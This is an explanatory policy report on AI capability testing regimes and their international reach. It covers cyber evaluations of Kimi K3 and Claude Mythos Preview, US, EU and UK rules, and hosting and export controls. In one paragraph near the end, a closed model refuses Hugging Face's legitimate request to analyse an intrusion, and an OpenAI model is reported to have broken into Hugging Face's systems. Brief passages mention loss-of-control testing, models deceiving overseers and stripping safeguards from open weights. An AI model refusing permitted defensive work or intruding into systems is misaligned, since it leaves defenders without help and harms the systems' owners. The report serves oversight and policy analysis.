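# Can AI model capabilities be tested worldwide without broad international agreement?

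## What would a global testing regime have to do?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run these tests to check, for example, whether a new model writes better code than the last one. Governments focus on abilities that could cause serious harm, especially in frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of ability. Several governments have set up testing bodies, including the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. No treaty requires such tests, and the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have not agreed on common ones.

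### How a capability evaluation works

Evaluators first choose a danger to test for. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four that recur in policy documents from very different governments: cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Evaluators then need tasks that stand in for the danger, since they cannot, for example, let a model attack a working hospital.

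A July 2026 test shows the remaining steps. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights, the model's trained parameters, by 27 July. That would make Kimi K3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

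The test included ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a real, recent flaw in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached that last stage. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

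The institutes also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 a foothold in the network and ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one of the ten attempts.

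The result depends on the number of attempts and the token limit. If the testers had stopped after one attempt, they would most likely have recorded that Kimi K3 could not complete the attack. In April 2026 AISI had run the same simulation on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the simulation, in three attempts out of ten, and its performance was still improving when the tokens ran out. Such a score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, and two teams that put in different amounts can report different scores for the same model.

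To act on test scores, a global regime would have to set a threshold, the level at which an ability counts as dangerous, and a consequence for crossing it. The Kimi K3 assessment had neither. The two institutes compared the model with others and judged that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody has given it access. They added that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets may be harder. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot then released the weights for download. Anthropic, by contrast, had limited Mythos Preview to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. Both models could complete the same simulated attack, though not equally often, and in each case the developer decided how widely to release the model.

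The steps are the same for other dangers, but good tasks are harder to find. A model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti has therefore suggested working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Tests for loss of human control have to cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, because a model able to deceive its overseers is more worrying if it is also inclined to do so.

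Testing a model's capabilities also differs from testing its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed US models whose safeguards the testers had disabled, to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have their safeguards on. The institutes reported separately that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Strong safeguards can make a dangerous ability tolerable for a time in a closed model, but they offer much less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away.

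### The four parts of a regime

A testing regime is the whole set of rules, testers, access rights and consequences that determines which models are tested and what happens as a result. It has four parts: coverage, access, common measurement and consequences.

Coverage is the set of models that fall under the rules. Nobody can test every model in depth, so most proposals use a simple first filter, the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and regulators can measure it before they know anything else about the model. Proposals differ widely on the threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, while the Strategic Foresight Group, whose report GCSP describes, favours a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ combined with evidence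 of unusual ability. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of a million. Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, so someone has to keep revising it. A rule that applies only at release also misses internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company.

Access covers who may test a model and how deeply. In spring 2026, only the British institute had been able to test Mythos Preview directly, and EU authorities had very little insight into it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A European Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. The EU's cybersecurity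 agency has since begun testing two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of them after months of negotiation, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The depth of access matters as much as getting it, because a tester who can only use the public version of a closed model runs into its safeguards and may never see its full ability. Even with Kimi K3, the hosting arrangements allowed the two institutes to run only some of their cyber tests, which widened the margin of error of their overall estimate.

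Common measurement means that different testers' results are comparable. The figures of 17 and 28.5 steps can be compared because both come from the same simulated network. Without shared tasks, budgets and scoring, two governments could each test a model honestly and reach opposite conclusions. But shared methods do not guarantee that every government will believe the results. American and British officials may find the Kimi K3 result convincing, but officials in Beijing have an obvious reason to doubt what competitors' governments conclude about a Chinese model.

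Consequences are the actions that follow a bad result. Under many treaty proposals, a developer's permission to continue training or release the model depends on the result. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of safety institutes the authority to pause development. Milder consequences can also be useful. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI urged organisations to install security updates and tighten access controls because it thought more models with similar abilities were likely to follow. Such advice gives defenders time to prepare, provided attackers do not get the model first.

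### Why testing crosses borders, and what would count as working

A country could build all four parts at home and still be exposed to harm from AI developed elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons why researchers want international agreements in addition to national rules. First, harm from AI can cross borders. Second, competing states may neglect safety to avoid falling behind. Third, the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so verifying compliance will probably require several countries.

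The first reason is more pressing because abilities spread quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on 7 April 2026. Kimi K3, which was made in another country and could soon be downloaded anywhere, came out 100 days later and also completed it, though less reliably. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and it has since measured a narrower gap. A government that tests only its own companies' models therefore gets some months' warning of what foreign models will be able to do, but has no control over those models. It is also unclear how far a country's law applies to a model that nobody offers there. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, treats it as an open question whether the AI Act would cover a model that its developer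 blocks in the EU but that someone uses to hack systems there.

A testing regime therefore works if dangerous models are tested wherever they are made, other governments believe the testers, the results arrive early enough to act on, and a bad result changes what happens. The Kimi K3 test meets this standard only in part. Two governments tested a model from a third country, but they published their results a week after the model's release and only four days before the planned release of its weights, which nobody can recall after download. There is no sign that the results altered Moonshot's plans.

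### What makes a rule binding

Testing rules can have three legal footings: national law, non-binding cooperation and treaty.

If a developer breaks a national law, a regulator can fine it or keep its product off the market, and courts can enforce the decision. The EU's AI Act also has legally binding rules and fines for those who do not comply, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

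Non-binding cooperation covers declarations, shared guidelines, joint tests and voluntary promises by companies. A government or company that withdraws breaks no law, and the main consequence is damage to its reputation. The Carnegie Endowment expected early progress on AI to rely on such arrangements, because negotiating and ratifying a treaty is slow and, for many AI issues, would be impossible in the short and medium term.

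A treaty binds states, but less strongly than a statute binds a company. Under international law, a state that ratifies a treaty is obliged to the other parties to carry it out. No world police force will compel it to do so, so enforcement depends largely on the other parties, which can protest, withhold benefits or stop complying themselves. Most treaties also leave each state to pass the national laws that its companies must obey, so a treaty on testing would still need national laws to put it into effect.

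The one binding international treaty on AI illustrates the delay between signing and ratification. The EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is not a substitute for a treaty on tests for dangerous capabilities.

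### What the summits committed states to

Governments have discussed such tests mainly at a series of AI summits, all of which ended in non-binding texts. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing. The EU and a smaller group of ten countries, which did not include China, went further in a separate statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), which the UK government published the next day. They accepted a growing role in seeing that outside testers examine frontier models before and after release, and they planned to work towards shared methods.

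In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (May 2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit. Their examples were models that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. China attended the Seoul meeting but does not appear among the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies, only one of them Chinese (Zhipu AI), separately promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models.

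The Paris summit of February 2025 focused on investment and adoption instead. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that safety seemed to have vanished from the official documents, and lists no thresholds among the agreed actions. China signed the final declaration, but the United States and the UK did not. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, and the UK found it too vague on global governance and national security. Both were among the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That declaration favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and contains no commitment to capability testing.

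China and the United States have both signed two summit texts, one at Bletchley and one in New Delhi, but neither text requires states to test anything. China did not sign the documents in which governments accepted a role in outside testing. Switzerland plans to host another summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027.

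## What do national testing rules require today?

The summit texts do not require anyone to test a model, so any legal duty to test must come from national or EU law. Among the United States, the EU and the UK, only the EU requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models for dangerous abilities and gives a public authority the right to test those models itself. The US federal government runs a voluntary scheme whose detailed terms are secret. Three US states have passed laws that make developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, but none of these laws prescribes a test. The UK has an experienced testing institute, but it needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release.

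### The US executive order, step by step

Until spring 2026, federal testing rested mainly on agreements between CAISI and individual companies. On 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). By then, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview had changed the debate in Washington. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, but that its senior officials were now even discussing compulsory licences modelled on drug approval. President Trump chose a voluntary scheme instead. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

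As a first step, the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because this threshold depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it, it avoids the problem that compute thresholds go out of date. But outsiders cannot know where the threshold is or how thoroughly the testers draw out a model's abilities. The order's testing provisions cover only cyberattack, not help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

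The NSA's director then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that release, not from the public launch, so officials could see a model well over a month before the public does. The order sets no minimum, so offering the government three days of access would also be within its terms.

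The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. A high score on the secret test thus leads mainly to a head start for defenders. The order gives the government no power to delay or stop a release, and it expressly rules out using the testing section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

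### A framework that few people have read

The order left the practical details to a framework that officials would design with developers. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day White House staff went through it with invited companies. The administration planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allied testers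 such as AISI could lose early access to American models.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk." While the government reviews a model, employees have only limited access to it, and it must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. At the August meeting, they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results than testing an early version, but it leaves less time to fix any problems testers find, and the company may already have used the model internally for months.

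According to Axios, the framework excludes open models entirely. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall published weights. The framework would not cover a model like Kimi K3 even if an American company had made it, although CAISI can still test such models separately, as it did in July. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text.

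Another criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The officials whom the director has to consult do not solve this problem, because they all work for the same administration. There are good reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret, since published tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. The federation's proposal would keep the tasks secret but use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST, the standards agency that houses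 CAISI, would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would probably make the results more credible within the United States, but it would reassure foreign governments less, because the assessors would be working under contract to the Pentagon.

CAISI's role has become less clear. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on Wall Street Journal reporting. The pause was either short or incomplete, because CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. That assessment does not show how much the public will learn about tests of American models.

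### How voluntary is the federal scheme?

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one instead. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has now seen what may happen to a company that displeases the government.

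The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning advocacy group and a critic of the administration, but Bullock, who wants stronger federal oversight, also calls the Fable decision de facto licensing. Both accept that the decision may have been justified, but they object that the government had to improvise with powers not designed for AI models, gave Anthropic no due process, and had no published standard for the company to meet. There is less evidence of a general licensing system, only one forced withdrawal and one launch that a company delayed by about two weeks on request. (A later version, Fable 5.2, went on general release in November, according to Anthropic.) These cases show that the US government can quickly keep a closed model off the market, but developers and other governments cannot tell from them what test result would lead it to do so again.

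### State laws and bills in Congress

The binding American rules are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds trigger action, how it protects the model's weights and how it makes decisions about internal use. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report covering its risk assessments. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in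 New York.

Under both laws, the developer tests its own model by its own methods. State officials have no right to run tests themselves, and no test score prevents a model's release. A developer can therefore comply by doing very little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which met California's requirement with a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. He sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. The laws do give outsiders something to hold companies to. They also partly cover internal deployment, which the federal scheme does not because it focuses on release.

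Illinois went further on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law rather than measuring what its model can do. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because the law gives Illinois no explicit rule-making powers and the state lacks the staff to supervise auditors closely.

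Since developers sell the same models nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard. Congress may replace them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make large developers hire federally licensed auditors every six months to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. CAISI would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock called this the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written, because courts might read the ban on state laws broadly. He also found it unclear what a company would have to do if an auditor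 judged its precautions inadequate.

The broad draft has not become law, but its sponsors have since put its rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the new bill keeps the published frameworks and adds an annual compliance audit. Licensed auditors would also continually assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. This would give the government a lawful way to do what it did to Fable 5 with export controls. The bill would also override state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two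 House committees. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Unlike these proposals, a bill that has been before the Senate since 2025 would make developers submit models to the government for testing before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

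### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is closer to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill than to anything now in force in the United States, though under the Act the developer runs the first round of tests. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

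Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. An open-weight model above the threshold therefore needs the same evaluations as a closed one, unlike under the American framework. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

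The Act contains little detail on how to test. The detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must write a framework that defines risk tiers, at least partly by what a model can do, and states which tiers it considers acceptable. It must then test the model thoroughly enough to match what a determined misuser could achieve, and give its evaluators suitable access, including, where appropriate, access to a version with few safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

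Before release, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough. If the risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, it has promised not to go ahead until it has reduced them. This is a stronger consequence than any in Executive Order 14409. The company still sets the criteria, but the AI Office can challenge them if they look too lenient.

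Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions about how it complies.

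The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as software for screening job applicants, and did not change these dates.

Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who can be given access to the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that break the rules or refuse access face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

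The reported activity so far concerns access more than penalties. It is unclear how much the Commission's new powers helped the EU's cybersecurity agency gain access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A fine within the first four months would have been surprising, because the Commission must first present its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU has the most complete rules of the three, but there is little evidence yet of how they work against a company that resists.

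### The United Kingdom

Britain, by contrast, has built up its testers before passing any law. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute entitles it to see a model. To test a closed model before release, it first reaches an agreement with the developer, which also sets how long the testers have and which version they see. It needs no permission to test an open-weight model once the weights are public. No compute figure or capability score triggers a test, so AISI uses its judgement to choose which models to test, within the limits of what companies offer.

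AISI can report a bad result to the developer, which may then strengthen the model's safeguards or delay the release. It can also brief the rest of the government and publish its findings with advice for defenders, as it did after testing Mythos Preview. It cannot block the model or fine the developer.

Voluntary testing has worked better than this list of missing powers would suggest. It gave AISI direct access to Mythos Preview when the EU, which had a binding law but could not yet enforce it, had none. Companies have reasons to cooperate with a competent tester. They learn about weaknesses that their own staff missed, and a good relationship with one government may help prevent stricter rules. But the arrangement is weakest in the case that matters most, because a developer that expects a damaging result, or is in a hurry to release, can decline and AISI cannot compel it.

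Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but no such law has followed. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain hopes to win support for such principles, to be called a Manchester Compact, during its 2027 G20 presidency.

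This order of events has some merit, because most of the companies that a British law would bind are American, and they could respond by launching later in Britain or sharing less with AISI. Yet the government could pass a modest law, such as one giving AISI a right of access before release, without waiting for anyone else. Until it does, British testing depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

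### The rules side by side

| | US federal scheme | US state laws | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Score on a classified cyber benchmark; closed models only, by press accounts | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; heaviest duties for large developers | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or designation by the Commission | Agreement with the developer; none needed once weights are public |
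| **Tester** | Federal agencies, led by the NSA; CAISI under separate agreements | The developer; in Illinois an auditor will check compliance | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can also test | AISI |
| **Timing** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Report due by the time of release | Before release and throughout the model's life | Before or after release |
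| **Compulsory?** | No, though the government has applied pressure | Yes for publishing and reporting; no set test | Yes; signing the Code is optional | No |
| **After a bad result** | Early access for defenders; no set power to block, but export controls used once | No automatic bar on release; fines for breaking publishing and reporting duties | Required fixes, restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaches | Advice to the developer and to defenders |

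## How far does one country's rule reach, and what escapes it?

An EU or US testing law can bind a Chinese developer only if that developer needs something from Europe or America, such as customers, servers or chips. Governments have four tools that don't require the consent of the developer's own government. They can set conditions for selling in their market, place duties on companies that host models, control exports, and test any model whose weights are public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good case for judging these tools because it is a Chinese model with public weights that many American companies wanted to use and some American officials wanted to keep out.

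### Market access conditions

A market access condition lets a company sell a product in a country only if the product meets that country's requirements. If the market is large, companies often follow its rules everywhere, because making one version costs less than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the influence of EU rules on products sold outside Europe. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is hard to divide between markets.

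AI models fit this account only partly. Test results carry over well, since a developer that has examined a model for the EU will probably build any resulting safeguards into every version. But a closed model is easy to divide between markets, because the developer can switch it off in one country or launch it there months later. US companies officially keep their models out of China, for example, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese researchers and companies reach them through proxies abroad. People in a country can therefore keep using a model after its developer has stopped selling it there.

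A developer would comply with a testing rule if complying cost less than leaving the market. Suppose a closed model would earn €300 million in the EU during the year before its successor replaces it. The required tests cost €10 million and delay the EU launch by two months, which loses a sixth of the revenue, or €50 million. The developer complies, because complying costs €60 million and leaving costs €300 million. A smaller company with €9 million of EU revenue would pay the same €10 million for tests and lose €1.5 million to the delay. It leaves, because the total of €11.5 million is more than it would earn in the EU.

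Now suppose the first developer earns €3 billion worldwide. Holding back the launch everywhere until the EU tests were finished would cost it €500 million over the two months, more than all its EU revenue, so it would launch elsewhere first. A market access condition can therefore get a model tested before Europeans use it, but people elsewhere will often be using it before the tests are finished.

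A country has less leverage over open weights, because the developer earns nothing from a free download and weights released in one country are available in all of them. A regulator could still threaten Moonshot's income from its paid service and licences. But once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, Europeans could download them whatever the EU required. The Commission gained its enforcement powers six days later, and it is unclear whether the Commission could collect a fine from a developer with few assets in Europe.

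### Duties on cloud providers and hosting sites

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most users will rent access from a company that runs the model for them. Many such companies are American. Two days before Kimi K3 came out, MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposed using this reliance on American companies to enforce safety testing. Under the proposal, cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, could host a foreign open model only if it had passed American safety tests.

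Hosts do little of this testing now. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, found only one major provider that had publicly claimed to test a Chinese model specifically: Microsoft, which tested DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now leaves the safety evaluation of such models to the customer. Kimi K3's licence could make hosts even less independent, because it requires any company with annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. The company's customers might never see the terms.

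The US government may already have the legal power to restrict Chinese AI models. A Commerce Department programme for information technology supply chains lets it prohibit products from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. The department used it in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and in 2025 against a whole category of Chinese technology for internet-connected cars. One article suggests that the department could also bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing traffic to servers in China.

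A duty on hosts to block banned models would reach ordinary businesses more reliably than attackers. A criminal group can rent servers in a country without the rule, and a company with its own servers doesn't need a host. Anyone can also retrain a banned model and upload it under another name, and hosts may not recognise it.

A ban on Chinese AI models would also harm people defending against cyberattacks. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), on its own servers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026).

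### The argument over banning Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less to use than comparable American models. US officials quickly accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training it on the stronger model's output. Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from any other model.

The release dates are some evidence that Moonshot did not distil Kimi K3 from Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so the public had access for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also concluded that Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing to Kimi K3. The dates do not rule out distillation from older models.

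Officials floated responses including a declaration of national emergency that would restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and warning letters from regulators. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the dispute this set off in Silicon Valley. On 27 July, 179 AI companies sent the administration a letter asking for continued access to open models already available worldwide, "with proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. The letter did not mention China. Anthropic, which did not sign it, opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model.

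MacCarthy proposed testing all capable models, American or Chinese, for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control, both before and after release. Any model that passed could enter the US market, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. China could hardly object in principle, since it already makes developers submit public models to its internet regulator, which checks that they comply with Chinese censorship rules.

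Unlike a ban, this proposal gives a foreign developer a reason to cooperate. If Washington excludes Moonshot because of where it is based or how it trained its model, Moonshot gains nothing by passing a safety test. MacCarthy also argues that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products, rather than rely on national security powers.

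*Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes a rival proposal that also begins with tests, because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. But it would use the results to decide which Chinese models to restrict, while tighter chip controls held back their developers. Its standards would also cover a model's "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A Chinese developer that obeys China's content rules probably could not meet that standard, so in practice the test would exclude Chinese models even if they were safe in other respects.

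So far the US government has mainly restricted its own purchases of Chinese AI. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products (Tao, 2026, *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). The same month, Amazon's cloud division began offering customers GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). A wider ban would be expensive. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

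### Export controls on chips

Frontier models need thousands of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. A government that controls the supply could in theory allow sales only to developers that submit to tests. The United States has instead used its controls to slow Chinese developers.

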